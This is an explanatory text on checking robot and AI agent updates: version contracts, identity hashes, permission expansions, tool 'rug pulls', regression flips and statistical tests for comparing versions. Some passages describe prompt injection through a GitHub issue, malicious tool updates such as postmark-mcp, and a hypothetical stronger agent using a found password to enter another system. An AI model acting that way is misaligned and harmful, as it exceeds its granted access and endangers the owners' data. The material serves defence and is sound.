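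Qin and colleagues propose stricter rules for robots, under which a bug fix may not change the manifest, and a middle-number release may reduce the resources a module needs but not increase them. Any change that could invalidate an existing use or approval requires a new first number, even if the inputs and outputs stay the same. The grasping module that began to need a graphics processor would have to become version 2.0, whereas ordinary practice might allow 1.1.

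Developers must do more under these rules, but they still apply the rules themselves. If a manifest does not mention grip force, a developer could publish a version that grips 40% harder as a bug fix. An owner can use the version number to decide which updates to examine first, but should compare the manifests for every update, even when the number suggests a harmless change.

### A test on documented robot faults

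In *ECM Contracts*, Qin and colleagues tested whether complete manifests, which they call contracts, would have revealed faults that other developers had already documented. Testing on faults from other people's robots is unusual in this field. They took 32 faults from ROBUST, a collection of 221 reproduced bugs in seven ROS systems, excluding bugs that did not concern the fit between modules, and another 16 from public reports about ROS 2, the newer generation of ROS.

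For each fault, the researchers reconstructed the modules' contracts from their published interfaces and ran the checker on them. They had frozen the checker's code beforehand and recorded its digest, so they could not adjust the rules to suit a case. A prediction counted only if the checker rejected the combination and identified the right kind of conflict.

The contracts predicted 10 of the 32 ROBUST faults (31%) and 10 of the 16 ROS 2 faults (62%). The best of the simpler checks, which compared message types, delivery settings or version numbers, predicted at most 19%. The difference is statistically significant in both collections (p = 0.0078 and p = 0.016). These p-values would result if the contracts predicted eight ROBUST faults and seven ROS 2 faults that the simpler check missed, and the simpler check predicted none that the contracts missed. The advantage therefore rests on about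 15 faults.

Qin and colleagues divide a contract into six dimensions. The results differ greatly across these dimensions, and a fault can count under more than one.

| Dimension | What the contract declares | Documented faults predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Input and output types, units, reference points, time limits | 4 of 14 in ROBUST, 0 of 5 in ROS 2; simpler checks caught some of the same faults |
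| Behaviour | Conditions before, during and after a run | None in ROBUST, 3 of 6 in ROS 2; a simpler check caught the same three |
| Resources | Sensors, motors, computing power, parts that only one module may use | 2 of 4 in ROS 2; simpler checks caught none |
| Permissions | Places, data, networks and forces the module may use | No documented fault to test |
| Recovery | Kinds of failure, retries, safe stop, state to return to | None in ROBUST, 0 of 2 in ROS 2 |
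| Version | Dependencies, and changes since the previous version | 6 of 18 in ROBUST, 5 of 7 in ROS 2 |

Resources and versions account for most of the gain. The behaviour dimension added nothing in this test, because the three faults it caught were mismatched delivery settings, which ROS 2 already detects when two programs connect. Qin and colleagues describe permissions and recovery as forward-looking, meaning that safety standards give reasons to declare them but no documented fault yet shows that doing so helps. The test therefore barely covers two of the four ways an update can fail, inadequate rules and a broken return to the old version.

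The main weakness of the study is that the researchers knew about the faults when they reconstructed the contracts, so they could have unintentionally included the details that revealed them. To test for this, they gave other people 15 short descriptions of module interfaces with every mention of a fault removed. These readers found all six conflicts in signature, resources and delivery settings, and flagged none of the combinations that worked.

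The checker had inferred some version conflicts only because an interface's digest had changed while the first version number had not. The readers did not find these conflicts, and Qin and colleagues removed the rule. It had accounted for 8 of the 14 version faults credited to the checker in ROBUST, and removing it lowered the overall result there from 56% to 31%. In a further test, an AI agent that did not know about the faults reconstructed the contracts for every successful prediction. It confirmed 20 of these predictions and led the researchers to withdraw or downgrade three others, which lowered the ROS 2 result from 71% to 62%. These corrections make the remaining predictions more credible, though no independent team has yet reconstructed the full set.

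A checker that rejected everything would also predict every fault, so the researchers tested it on combinations that should pass. It accepted all 16 from which they had removed the documented mismatch, but this was an easy test because the checker looks for exactly those mismatches. It also accepted five of six real repaired versions. It wrongly rejected the sixth because it detected that a module still used a function whose form had changed, but could not detect that the developers had rewritten the module to match.

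If this kind of check rejects an update, the owner has good reason to investigate. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the checker missed 22 of the 32 ROBUST faults and 6 of the 16 in ROS 2. Many faults don't show up in a module's declared interface, and engineers can find those only by running the new version.

### One identity for many versions

Any digest that covers a robot's software changes with every update. Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026), in *ICAN-DEPLOY*, consider this a problem for robots that need certification. If a certificate refers to a digest of everything on the robot, each new version of a skill produces a robot to which the certificate no longer refers. They propose an identity that stays the same when skills change:

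identity_hash = H(m_prompt ‖ h_env ‖ h_policy ‖ h_registry ‖ h_persona ‖ v_rt)

H is the SHA-256 hash function, and ‖ means the values are joined end to end. m_prompt is the text that sets the agent's general behaviour, and v_rt is the version of the runtime software. The other values are digests of the rules for the environment (h_env), the rules for actions (h_policy), the names of the robot's capabilities (h_registry) and the persona the operator assigned (h_persona).

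For a robot that can grasp and place objects, h_registry covers the names "grasp" and "place" but not the versions of those skills, which the system stores in a separate table. So replacing version 1.0.0 of the grasping skill with 1.1.0 leaves the identity unchanged. Adding a third skill or editing the rules produces a new identity.

Qin and colleagues ran 100 upgrade cycles on a simulated robot arm. In each cycle, the new version went through a 30-second trial before it became active. The identity hash was the same at all 400 recorded steps. For comparison, the researchers changed one setting so that the hash also covered the version table. Every cycle then produced three different hashes, one before the trial, one during it and one after the new version became active.

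Both results were inevitable. A change of version cannot affect a formula that leaves out version numbers. The researchers also supplied a mathematical proof and two automated checks, but they admit that "three independent corroborations of a tautology are still a tautology." They reply that the comparison variant shows how easily a small change to the formula would destroy the property. This is true, and it confirms that the software does what its designers intended, but it has no bearing on whether a certifier should accept the formula.

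For an owner, the important claim is that a robot certified once could receive any number of new skill versions under the same certificate, as long as the names stay the same. Qin and colleagues themselves give the main reason to doubt this, writing that "identity invariance is not behavioural invariance" and that version 1.42.0 of a grasping skill might apply much more force than version 1.0.0 without changing the hash. In the earlier gripper example, a certifier might have approved the robot after measuring its grip under version 1.2. After the update to version 1.3, the certificate would still match the robot's identity, but the measurements would no longer describe its grip.

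None of the hash's six values is a digest of the planner's language model, the calibration or the stored memory, all of which also affect behaviour. The hash also does not protect against a substituted file. If an attacker replaced the grasping skill with a malicious one of the same name, the identity would not change, and only a check of the file's own digest or signature would reveal the attack.

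One certificate could reasonably cover later versions if the certifier approved a set of limits and a testing procedure. The owner would need evidence that the limits were still in force and that each new version had passed the tests. The hash provides a small part of that evidence by showing that the rule files have not changed. For the rest, Qin and colleagues rely on separate checks of each new version, including contracts of the kind tested in *ECM Contracts*. Those contracts missed more than half of the documented faults across the two collections, and nobody has shown that they detect a worse grip. Whether an authority would accept such a certificate is also a legal question.

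Uptane takes the opposite approach and sends new signed metadata with every update. Qin and colleagues argue that this would be too much work for robots whose skills change every day. They imagine a fleet of a million self-driving vehicles that each receive one upgrade a week. If every upgrade created a new identity, certifiers, insurers and regulators would have to process a million changes a week, each of which might take hours or days.

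But a computer can sign a new list of files in a fraction of a second. The expense in this example comes from renewing the certification, which is required by a certifier's rule about which changes need a new review. A vehicle under Uptane also keeps its identity through updates, because its identification number and the serial numbers of its control units stay the same when its software list changes.

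Robot owners can likewise record a lasting identity for each robot and the digest of every module in each version. After an accident, investigators can use the identity to find all of that robot's records and the digests to determine which grasping skill was in control at the time.

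## Finding permissions that an update adds

An update can be compatible with the rest of the system and still add access that nobody intended. A permission expansion is an update that lets a robot or agent reach data, tools, actuators (motors and other moving parts) or places it could not reach before. Software can quickly compare the old and new permission lists, but engineers have the harder job of working out what an added permission makes possible in combination with the old ones, and of finding access that neither list mentions.

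### From two lists to a decision

Suppose a warehouse robot has a camera module that reads images, stores some of them and tells the planner where the shelves are. The candidate version also downloads correction data for the lens from the maker's website, so it needs network access. The engineer lists the permissions of both versions and takes the set difference, meaning everything in the new list that is not in the old one:

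P_old = {read camera, use local storage}

P_new = {read camera, use local storage, use network}

P_new \ P_old = {use network}

Reading the camera was harmless while the images stayed on the robot, but a module that can also use the network can send pictures of the staff out of the building, along with every image already in storage, which may go back months. A reviewer who looks only at the difference may miss this, because many modules use the network and a small download harms nobody.

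When an update adds a permission, the engineer traces where data could travel once that permission is combined with the existing ones. If the active version has n permissions, one addition creates n new pairs to examine. For example, adding network access to a version that already has camera and storage access creates two pairs, camera with network and storage with network. Data may also pass through several modules. If the camera module saves images to a shared folder and a backup module uploads that folder, the robot can send images out although neither module could do so alone. Engineers therefore have to trace these paths through the whole system, even when only one module changes.

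Software agents have the same problem, because permission to read data does not limit where a program sends it. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that could read its conversation history and send messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. Each permission is ordinary, but together they allow the agent to leak private conversations. Reading the history could also expose the agent again to an instruction that a stranger had hidden in a GitHub issue, so the stranger could influence how the agent used its access.

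Next, the engineer checks whether existing rules constrain the new paths and decides what to do. Qin and colleagues' prototype has four possible outcomes: allow the candidate, allow it with restrictions, allow it only if a person approves, or reject it because the rules do not cover enough of what it can do. The camera module could have network access in a simulator, where there are no real people to photograph.

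In the warehouse, a restriction would probably be enough. A separate program could download the lens data and pass the file to the camera module, so the module would never need the network. If the maker also wants live images for remote repairs, a person responsible for the workplace has to decide whether to allow this. If the maker cannot explain why the module needs the network, the engineer should reject the update.

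Qin and colleagues tested their check on six simulated candidates that requested wider access, and it blocked all six. The researchers had planted these expansions in a form that comparing manifests could detect, so the result provides little evidence about updates whose manifests are incomplete.

### Declared and effective permissions

A module's declared permissions are those listed in its manifest. Its effective permissions are everything it can do while running, including through logins, other programs and other agents. The set difference is reliable only if engineers calculate it from the effective permissions.

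The gap between declared and actual permissions is large for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and often scripts that teach an agent a task. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that a user installs a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. The skill then runs with the command line, files, network access and credentials the agent already has. Its header may list tools approved in advance, but the specification makes this list optional and does not treat it as a full account of what the skill can do. An update could therefore leave the list unchanged while adding a script that uploads files. Half of the skills in the collection that the paper examines showed evidence that they could run commands, though a much smaller group looked malicious.

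Permission to run commands includes many other permissions, because a command can start other programs and read any file open to the agent's account. Credentials can also grant more than an agent needs. For example, an agent that only needs to read one code repository may have an access key that lets it delete all of them. Outside code can add permissions too. Google's *Permissions on Android* warns app developers that when they include a library, they inherit its permission requirements.

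A program may also get data through another program that has more access. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, found 307 pairs of Android apps from different developers in which one app exposed sensitive data to the other without asking the user. They tested 39 of these pairs on a phone, and a probe app with none of the permissions a user must approve obtained the data every time. A robot's camera module with no network access could similarly send out a picture by having a messaging agent attach it to a message.

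Engineers can find a module's effective permissions by listing the accounts, keys, devices, files and other programs it can reach, then doing the same for each of those programs. A more dependable method is to run each module under its own restricted account, so that the operating system blocks any direct action the manifest does not declare. Engineers still have to check what other programs will do for the module.

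Some agents can also extend their own access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses agents that install plugins, connect to new tool servers or edit their own instructions. A comparison of permissions made on the day of an update may be out of date after the agent's next action. Engineers should therefore treat permission to install tools as permission to use anything those tools can reach.

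### How much the existing rules cover

Policy coverage is the share of a candidate's possible ways of operating that existing rules constrain:

policy coverage = operating modes that a rule constrains ÷ all operating modes the candidate can reach

Suppose the new camera module can take photos or video, either sharp or with faces blurred. It can keep them on the robot, show them to an operator or send them over the network. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 modes. Under its existing rules, the warehouse deletes stored images after a day, lets only logged-in operators view them, and forbids sending video because it would slow the network.

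| Kind of image | Kept on the robot | Shown to an operator | Sent over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Blurred photo | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Sharp video | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Blurred video | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The rules cover 10 of the 12 modes, so policy coverage is 10 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.83. If the owner requires at least 0.90, the candidate fails.

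Now suppose the engineers add a rule that blurred photos may go only to the maker's server. Coverage rises to 11 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.92, which is above the threshold, but the robot can still send sharp photos of workers to anyone. Because the score counts every mode equally, a rule against sending sharp photos would have raised it by the same amount while removing the main danger. Qin and colleagues therefore also require a rule for every high-risk mode. If even one lacks a rule, the update should not be installed, even with a score of 0.99, because the robot needs only that mode to cause the harm.

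The score also depends on how engineers divide up the modes. Eight of the modes keep images on the robot or show them to an operator. If engineers split each of these into bright, dim and dark conditions, the eight become 24. The original rules then cover 26 of 28 modes, or 0.93, and the candidate passes although it is no safer. Engineers should settle the list of modes before they calculate the score. They also have to check that each rule is strong enough, because a mode counts as covered even if its rule is weak.

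### How Chrome and Android handle added permissions

Browsers and phones have for years handled updates that need new permissions, on a far larger scale than robots. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* describes how Chrome does this for extensions, which are small programs that add features to the browser. If an update needs more privilege than the user has granted, Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions and turn it back on. Leaving the active version in control while someone decides would usually be better for a robot, which may have to stop in the middle of a task if it suddenly loses a skill.

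Chrome compares the warning messages that go with permissions, not the permissions themselves. Some permissions that Google considers relatively harmless have no message. Others add no message because an existing permission already implies them. For example, an extension that can read the browsing history can already work out the user's most visited sites. This reduces the number of warnings, but Chrome will therefore not stop an update that creates a dangerous combination by adding a permission with no message.

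Chrome also compares the update with every permission the user has granted and not revoked. Suppose version 1 of an extension has a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 restores it. Chrome asks users who started with version 2 to approve the permission, but not those who started with version 1. This is a poor model for robots, because when an old permission returns after two years, the robot may have other modules that make the permission more dangerous. Engineers should instead compare the candidate with the active version.

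Android, Google's operating system for phones, divides permissions by risk. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android permissions for system developers*, the system grants some permissions at installation because it makes no sense to involve the user, while more sensitive ones require the user's consent. Camera access requires consent, but internet access does not. If an update to a phone's camera app added internet access, Android would grant it without asking the user, even though the app would then have both camera and internet access, as in the warehouse.

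Android also puts related sensitive permissions into groups. Once the user has granted an app one permission in a group, the app can get the others without asking. Google does this to limit the number of dialogs, but Akanji and colleagues point out that permissions in one group can carry very different risks. For example, an update could let an app that reads text messages to find login codes send messages too. If criminals then took over the app, they could use it to send messages to premium-rate numbers.

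Akanji and colleagues compared successive versions of 2,244,575 Android apps and found that 381,026 of them (17%) had added a permission in a group they already used. They inferred this from the apps' manifests, so the figure does not show how many users had granted the first permission. For nearly a quarter of these apps, the two versions also came from different app stores and may not have been successive updates on any phone. In tests on Android 16, the system granted the added permission without notice in all nine groups. The number of apps adding permissions this way fell from about 22,000 in 2016 to between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024.

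### Approval by habit

Asking a person about every addition would not solve the problem, because people who see many requests stop reading them. Akanji and colleagues summarise studies of Android's permission requests. Early versions of Android showed a full list of permissions before installation. Felt and colleagues found that users rarely understood the lists or acted on them, and Kelley and colleagues found that even simplified lists did not improve understanding. Android then began to ask when an app needed a permission, but users still struggled to make informed decisions. Wijesekera and colleagues found that users later regretted many of the permissions they had granted.

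According to notes from the Android Open Source Project, permission dialogs are meant to let users confirm a request they already expect rather than weigh a choice, and few people go back to the settings to review earlier decisions. Google has also offered administrators of company phones a setting that automatically reapproves an app, whatever new permissions it requests.

All of this evidence concerns phone users. An engineer responsible for a robot knows more and has more reason to be careful, but may also have dozens of modules to review. It therefore makes sense to ask the engineer only about added permissions that open a new path, and to describe that path. "This update lets the camera module send images outside the building" is easier to judge than "this update uses the network".

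Such questions need not be frequent. Akanji and colleagues built an app that notifies the user when an update adds a permission from a group the user has already approved. On one phone with 214 apps, it sent 23 notices in 96 days, about one every four days. They did not test whether people read the notices.

### Tools that change after approval

An agent's tools can change after someone has approved them, even if nobody has updated the agent. *ETDI* (2025) uses the term "rug pull" for a tool that its provider maliciously alters after the user has consented. In its example, a user approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". The provider later changes the tool, but not its name or version number, so that it also searches the user's documents for financial words and uploads what it finds. The client, which is the program that connects the agent to its tools, often records approvals only by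 the tool's name, so it does not ask the user to approve the changed tool.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, reports that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. A provider can rewrite the description that the language model reads, redirect requests to another server, or change the code without changing the description. Skills have the same weakness. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that approval applies to a skill's identity, not to a fixed version of its contents, so anyone who later modifies the skill inherits the original approval.

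Changes like these are common, though most are probably innocent. *Same Name, Different Server* examined 8,900 servers that had more than one published version in the MCP registry. Between versions, 51.1% changed their advertised description, software packages or web addresses. In 370 cases (4.2%), the address moved to a different host while the registered name stayed the same. Some owners may only have changed hosting companies, but an agent's private data would now go to a machine that nobody had approved.

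A harmful update may also need no new permission, as users of an email tool found in September 2025. According to Postmark, which sends email for other businesses, someone impersonated it by publishing a package called postmark-mcp on npm, and built up trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then secretly sent a blind copy of emails to an outside server. Koi Security, which discovered the change, found that the attacker had added a single line to Postmark's genuine code. Before the discovery, people were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*.

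The tool already had permission to send email, so comparing the old and new permissions would have shown no added permissions. A rule that let the tool connect only to Postmark would probably not have helped either, because a blind copy can go through the same email service as the original message. A rule that limited recipients, including hidden ones, could have stopped the blind copy, as could a reviewer who compared the code of the two versions and noticed the new line.

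### Fixed versions, digests and renewed approval

The simplest defence is to install an exact version of each tool and turn off automatic updates. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates the malicious behaviour of postmark-mcp from version 1.0.16. An owner who had locked the tool to the previous version would have avoided the hidden copies until someone approved the update.

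A fixed version is much less useful if the tool depends on a service that someone else runs. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same test requests to tools on 16 MCP servers over several weeks. Seven tools later gave different answers, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same. Some of this was normal, since one of the tools reports current conditions. But the answers of a tool that makes recommendations about Amazon's cloud services moved further and further from the original ones.

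Owners can also record a digest of the tool definition when they approve it. The client recomputes the digest whenever it connects, and refuses the tool if the digest has changed. *ETDI* proposes adding the provider's signature and a version number that the provider cannot reuse. As *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) explains, any functional change would then need a new signature and a new approval. But a digest of the definition does not cover the code behind it. The extra line in postmark-mcp, for example, could have left the definition unchanged. Owners who run the package themselves should therefore also record a digest of the package.

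Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, used 89 days of records from the MCP registry to test rechecking only the tools that change most often. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of later description changes among servers already in the registry. Most servers that changed their description had never done so before. Bharti recommends rechecking whenever the digest of a description changes and also checking the whole registry regularly.

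If a person had to approve every change again, approving would quickly become a habit too. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed a set of MCP servers and found that 54.6% of their original tools had later changed or disappeared. In Bharti's figures, 1.47% of servers changed something in their registry record on a typical day, and there were about two description changes per 1,000 servers. An agent with 50 typical servers would therefore produce roughly five requests a week if every record change needed approval, but only one every ten days if only description changes did. The registry's short descriptions are not the full tool definitions, so the real numbers could be quite different.

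A reasonable compromise is to have software compare every change and a person review only some of them. A spelling correction in a tool's description could pass after an automatic check for new instructions. A new input, default value, web address or permission should require someone to approve the tool again, and until they do, the tool should stay on its old version or stay off.

### A more capable model with the same access

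A permission list also does not show changes in what a model can do. Suppose a kitchen robot may move its arm anywhere in the room and no rule forbids it to touch the knives, but its current model cannot open the drawer that holds them. If an update enables the robot to open drawers, it can reach the knives, yet a comparison of the two versions' permissions will show no added permissions.

A software agent can change in the same way. An agent may have permission to read a company's files and run commands, but its model loses track after a few steps. With the same access, a more capable model might search thousands of files, find a forgotten password and use it to enter another system. The owner felt safe granting that access partly because the old model was not capable enough to misuse it.

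This also affects policy coverage, because it counts only the modes a candidate can reach. Suppose the old model had 12 modes and the rules covered 11 of them, for a score of 0.92. If the new model adds four modes that no rule mentions, the score falls to 11 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.69. Engineers therefore have to list the modes again when the model changes, even if the permissions do not. For a large learned model, this list will always be incomplete.

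*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests linking an agent's credentials to a digest of its model name, instructions, tools and memory. If any of these changed, the credentials would stop working until someone authorised the agent again. *Anumati* (2026) proposes a similar check for agents that agree to other services' usage policies. Each consent record includes a digest of the agent's model, tools and reasoning settings, and the agent must re-evaluate the policies if the digest changes.

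These digests can show that the agent has changed, but not whether it has become more capable. A small edit to the instructions changes the digest just as switching to a far stronger model does. The digest does not change if a supplier replaces a hosted model but keeps its name.

Owners can prepare for a stronger model by removing access that the old one had but never used. For each permission, they can ask whether they would grant it to a skilled person who might make mistakes or follow a stranger's instructions. For example, an agent's account may not need to read every file in the company, and a kitchen robot's owner can lock the knife drawer before installing the new model.

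## Comparing the behaviour of the old and new versions

To learn how a new version will behave, engineers run it and the old version on the same tasks and compare their execution traces. A comparison of permissions shows only what the new version may do. The behaviour of robots and agents varies from run to run, so a single run of each version reveals little. Before they start, the engineers have to decide what to measure, how large a decline they could accept and how many runs they need to detect a decline of that size.

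### From execution traces to measures

Qin and colleagues summarise each version's traces in six numbers, which measure success, time, retries, rule violations, anomalies (abnormal events that may not break a rule, such as a force close to the limit) and recoveries. The table gives one workable way to calculate each number.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Runs that reach the goal ÷ all runs | A run counts as a success even if the robot damaged something on the way |
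| Time | Median duration, and the duration that only 5% of runs exceed | If engineers leave out failed runs, a version that gives up on hard tasks looks faster |
| Retries | Repeated attempts ÷ all runs | Fewer retries can mean better first attempts or giving up sooner |
| Rule violations | Runs with an attempt to break a rule ÷ all runs | If the trace omits attempts that runtime enforcement blocked, the version looks obedient |
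| Anomalies | Runs with an abnormal event ÷ all runs | A new version that logs fewer events appears calmer |
| Recoveries | Failures after which the system reached a safe state ÷ all failures | The rate may rest on a handful of failures |

An update can change what a module logs, so the records used to compare the two versions should come from the surrounding system where possible, for example from a separate force sensor.

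Each measure also needs its own limit. If engineers combine the measures into one score, a gain in success can cancel out a loss of safety, as it could in the gripper example. Qin and colleagues therefore treat an update as suspicious when success improves but a safety measure gets much worse.

A limit on a measured rate can miss a real change. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, one faulty candidate raised the anomaly rate by 4 percentage points and passed the first screening because the limit was 5 points. A stricter limit would have stopped it, but would also have stopped more harmless candidates by chance. If two identical versions each have anomalies in 5% of runs and engineers run each version 50 times, the second will appear at least 5 points worse about one time in eight.

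### Updates that break tasks that used to work

Suppose the old version of an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and the new version completes 85. The new version may have kept the original 80 and added five. It may also have fixed 13 tasks and broken eight. Researchers call a task that the old version did correctly and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and the reverse a positive flip:

change in success rate = (positive flips − negative flips) ÷ number of tasks

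The average reflects only the difference between the number of tasks the update fixed (13) and the number it broke (eight). The eight broken tasks may matter more, because people have learned to rely on the system to do them. For example, a worker who has watched a robot place the same part correctly for a year has probably stopped checking its work.

An updated model can fail on inputs that the old version handled correctly. According to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Yan and colleagues studied this problem in image recognition in 2021, and Xie and colleagues extended the work to language models the same year. The paper tests updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points. For five of them, it reports results on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems, and each new model failed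 10 to 17 of those, so each of the five updates lost at least 8% of the working solutions.

The models in that study always chose the most likely next word, so repeating a test would have given the same answer. Most agents generate text partly at random, which produces false flips. If both versions have a 90% chance of succeeding at each task, running each once on 100 tasks will produce about nine negative flips even though nothing has changed. Engineers therefore need to repeat each task several times and look for tasks whose success rate has clearly fallen.

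One possible remedy is to keep the old model available and send it the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. The paper reports three examples in which the old model handled 10% of requests. In the best one, this caught 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two showed no clear gain, because the old model also failed at tasks that the new one would have done correctly.

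Recent research aims to prevent negative flips or to measure them in other parts of a system. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a method for models that sort images into categories. If a model scores the right category only slightly above another, a small shift during an update can change its answer, so the method aims to preserve the gap between the scores. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines the effects of replacing a retriever, the program that finds documents for a language model. A new retriever can return better results on average but worse results for particular queries.

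*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions, and limits how many correct answers the model may lose as it learns. The limit follows Xie and colleagues, who required the rate of negative flips to be zero or below a fixed ceiling during training. An owner who cannot retrain a model can use the same kind of ceiling as an installation check. For example, the owner might accept a new version only if at most 2% of previously reliable tasks, and none on a list of critical tasks, have become unreliable.

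### Showing that a new version is no worse

A small comparison can miss even a large decline. Engineers sometimes overlook this and conclude, after finding no statistically significant difference, that the new version is as good as the old one. A non-inferiority test is safer because it requires evidence that any decline is smaller than a margin, m, which the owner chooses before the tests.

Let d be the new version's true success rate minus the old version's. From the runs, engineers calculate a range of plausible values for d, with a 5% chance of error at each end. There are three possible results:

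- The candidate passes if the whole range lies above −m.
- It fails if the whole range lies below −m.
- The result is inconclusive if the range includes −m.

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and the old version succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and the new one in 88 of 100. The plausible range for the new version runs from 9.3 points worse to 5.3 points better, so the result is inconclusive. If the engineers run each version 1,000 times and find the same success rates, the range narrows to between 4.3 points worse and 0.3 points better, and the new version passes. For anomalies and rule violations, a higher rate is worse, so the signs are reversed.

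If the result is inconclusive, the old version should stay in control while engineers collect more runs or decide that the update is not worth the effort. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, also uses these three results and refers inconclusive ones to a person.

Bhardwaj's test for regressions, however, can miss a decline large enough to matter. A candidate fails only if the measured decline is both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest decline that matters. If the true decline is exactly that size, the measured one will be smaller about half the time. The result will then be inconclusive if the decline is statistically significant, and may be a pass if it is not. The test therefore detects such a decline only about half the time, although Bhardwaj's proof concludes that it reaches the intended detection rate, such as 90%.

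Small losses can also accumulate over several updates. If each of five updates lowers the success rate by 4 percentage points, all five could pass a test that allows a 5-point drop, and the final success rate would be 20 points lower. To prevent this, engineers can compare each candidate with a fixed reference version as well as the active one.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the change and on how often the owner will tolerate a wrong answer. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and a 90% chance of detecting a real decline, which statisticians call 90% power. If engineers measure both versions, the number of runs of each is approximately:

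n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] ÷ (p_old − p_new)²

Here p_old and p_new are the two rates, and 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and 90%. For a fall in success from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 215 runs of each version.

| Change to detect | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Success falls from 90% to 80%, and the old rate is already known | About 100 of the new version |
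| Success falls from 90% to 80%, and engineers measure both rates | About 215 of each version |
| Anomalies rise from 5% to 18% | About 99 of each version |
| Anomalies rise from 5% to 9% | About 693 of each version |

The same 215 runs are enough for a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin. If the old version succeeds 90% of the time, a candidate that is 10 points worse has about a 5% chance of passing, while an equally good one has more than a 90% chance.

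Small changes take many runs to detect. Detecting the large rise in anomalies in the gripper example would take about 99 runs of each version, but detecting a 4-point rise like the one that passed Qin and colleagues' screening would take about 693 runs of each if the old rate were 5%. At one grasp a minute, a robot arm would need 23 hours to test both versions on a single skill in a single set of conditions. Agents can run in parallel, but many runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 100 runs in each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

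These numbers also hold only if the runs are independent. If an arm grasps the same part from the same position 215 times, the results are weak evidence of how it will handle other parts and positions. The supplier of a hosted model may return a stored answer to a repeated request or replace the model during the test. Engineers can reduce these problems by varying the starting conditions and alternating between the two versions, so that a change in lighting or the network affects both equally.

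### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

If a new version fails its first ten runs, engineers don't need another 205 to reject it. But if they repeat an ordinary statistical test after every run and stop at the first significant result, the total risk of a false alarm rises well above 5%, because each test adds another chance of one. Sequential tests account for this repeated checking.

The best-known test that can stop early is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the old version's success rate is known to be 90%, and the engineers want to detect a fall to 80%. They keep a running score for the new version, starting at zero. Each success lowers the score by 0.118, because successes are slightly more likely at 90% than at 80%. Each failure raises it by 0.693, because failures are twice as likely at 80%. The new version passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails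 if it reaches 2.89, so twenty successes in a row are enough to pass and five failures in a row are enough to fail. On average, the test takes about 54 runs whether the rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%, roughly half of the 100 that a fixed-length test needs.

Saving trials matters most for physical robots, because each trial takes time, wears the machine and may need a person to reset the scene. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests of robots that handle objects often have only 10 to 60 trials. If the old version succeeds 90% of the time and engineers run each version 60 times, they can reliably detect a fall in the success rate only if it is about 20 percentage points or more.

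Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test called N-SCORE for comparing two policies, which in robotics means controllers that turn sensor readings into movements. It extends earlier work such as *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), whose test, STEP, uses only success or failure. N-SCORE also accepts partial credit, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after each pair of runs:

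new evidence = old evidence × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)]

The scores and the weight ξ all lie between 0 and 1, and N-SCORE sets ξ using only earlier runs. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Engineers can therefore check the evidence after every pair and stop when it reaches 20.

Snyder and colleagues applied the tests to recorded trials from an earlier study that had compared two policies. One was trained on many tasks and then adapted to a single task, and the other was trained from scratch on that task alone. The table shows how many real-robot runs of each policy the tests needed, up to a maximum of 50.

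| Task | N-SCORE with partial credit | STEP with success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up breakfast | 12 | 15 |
| Clearing a counter | 16 | 23 |
| Cutting an apple | 29 | Undecided after 50 |
| Cleaning up litter | 36 | Undecided after 50 |
| Bike rotor task | Undecided after 50 | Undecided after 50 |

Partial credit reduced the total from 500 robot trials to 286. In simulation, where the limit was 200 runs of each policy, it reduced the total by 70%, from 2,000 to 598. Fewer trials are needed because partial credit uses more of what happens in each run. If only complete success counts, a robot that completes nine of ten steps scores zero, the same as one that never moves.

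Some software updates may take more than 12 or 36 runs to assess, because the versions before and after a routine update may be much closer than these two policies, which were trained quite differently. Partial credit measures progress, not safety, so an arm that presses too hard could still earn full marks.

N-SCORE tests whether one policy is better than another, whereas an installation check needs evidence that the new version is not much worse than the old one. Engineers can adapt the formula by adding the margin to each difference in scores. The evidence then grows when the new version performs as well as the old one. If the new version is worse by more than the margin, the evidence still has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

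### What the AgentAssay experiments measured

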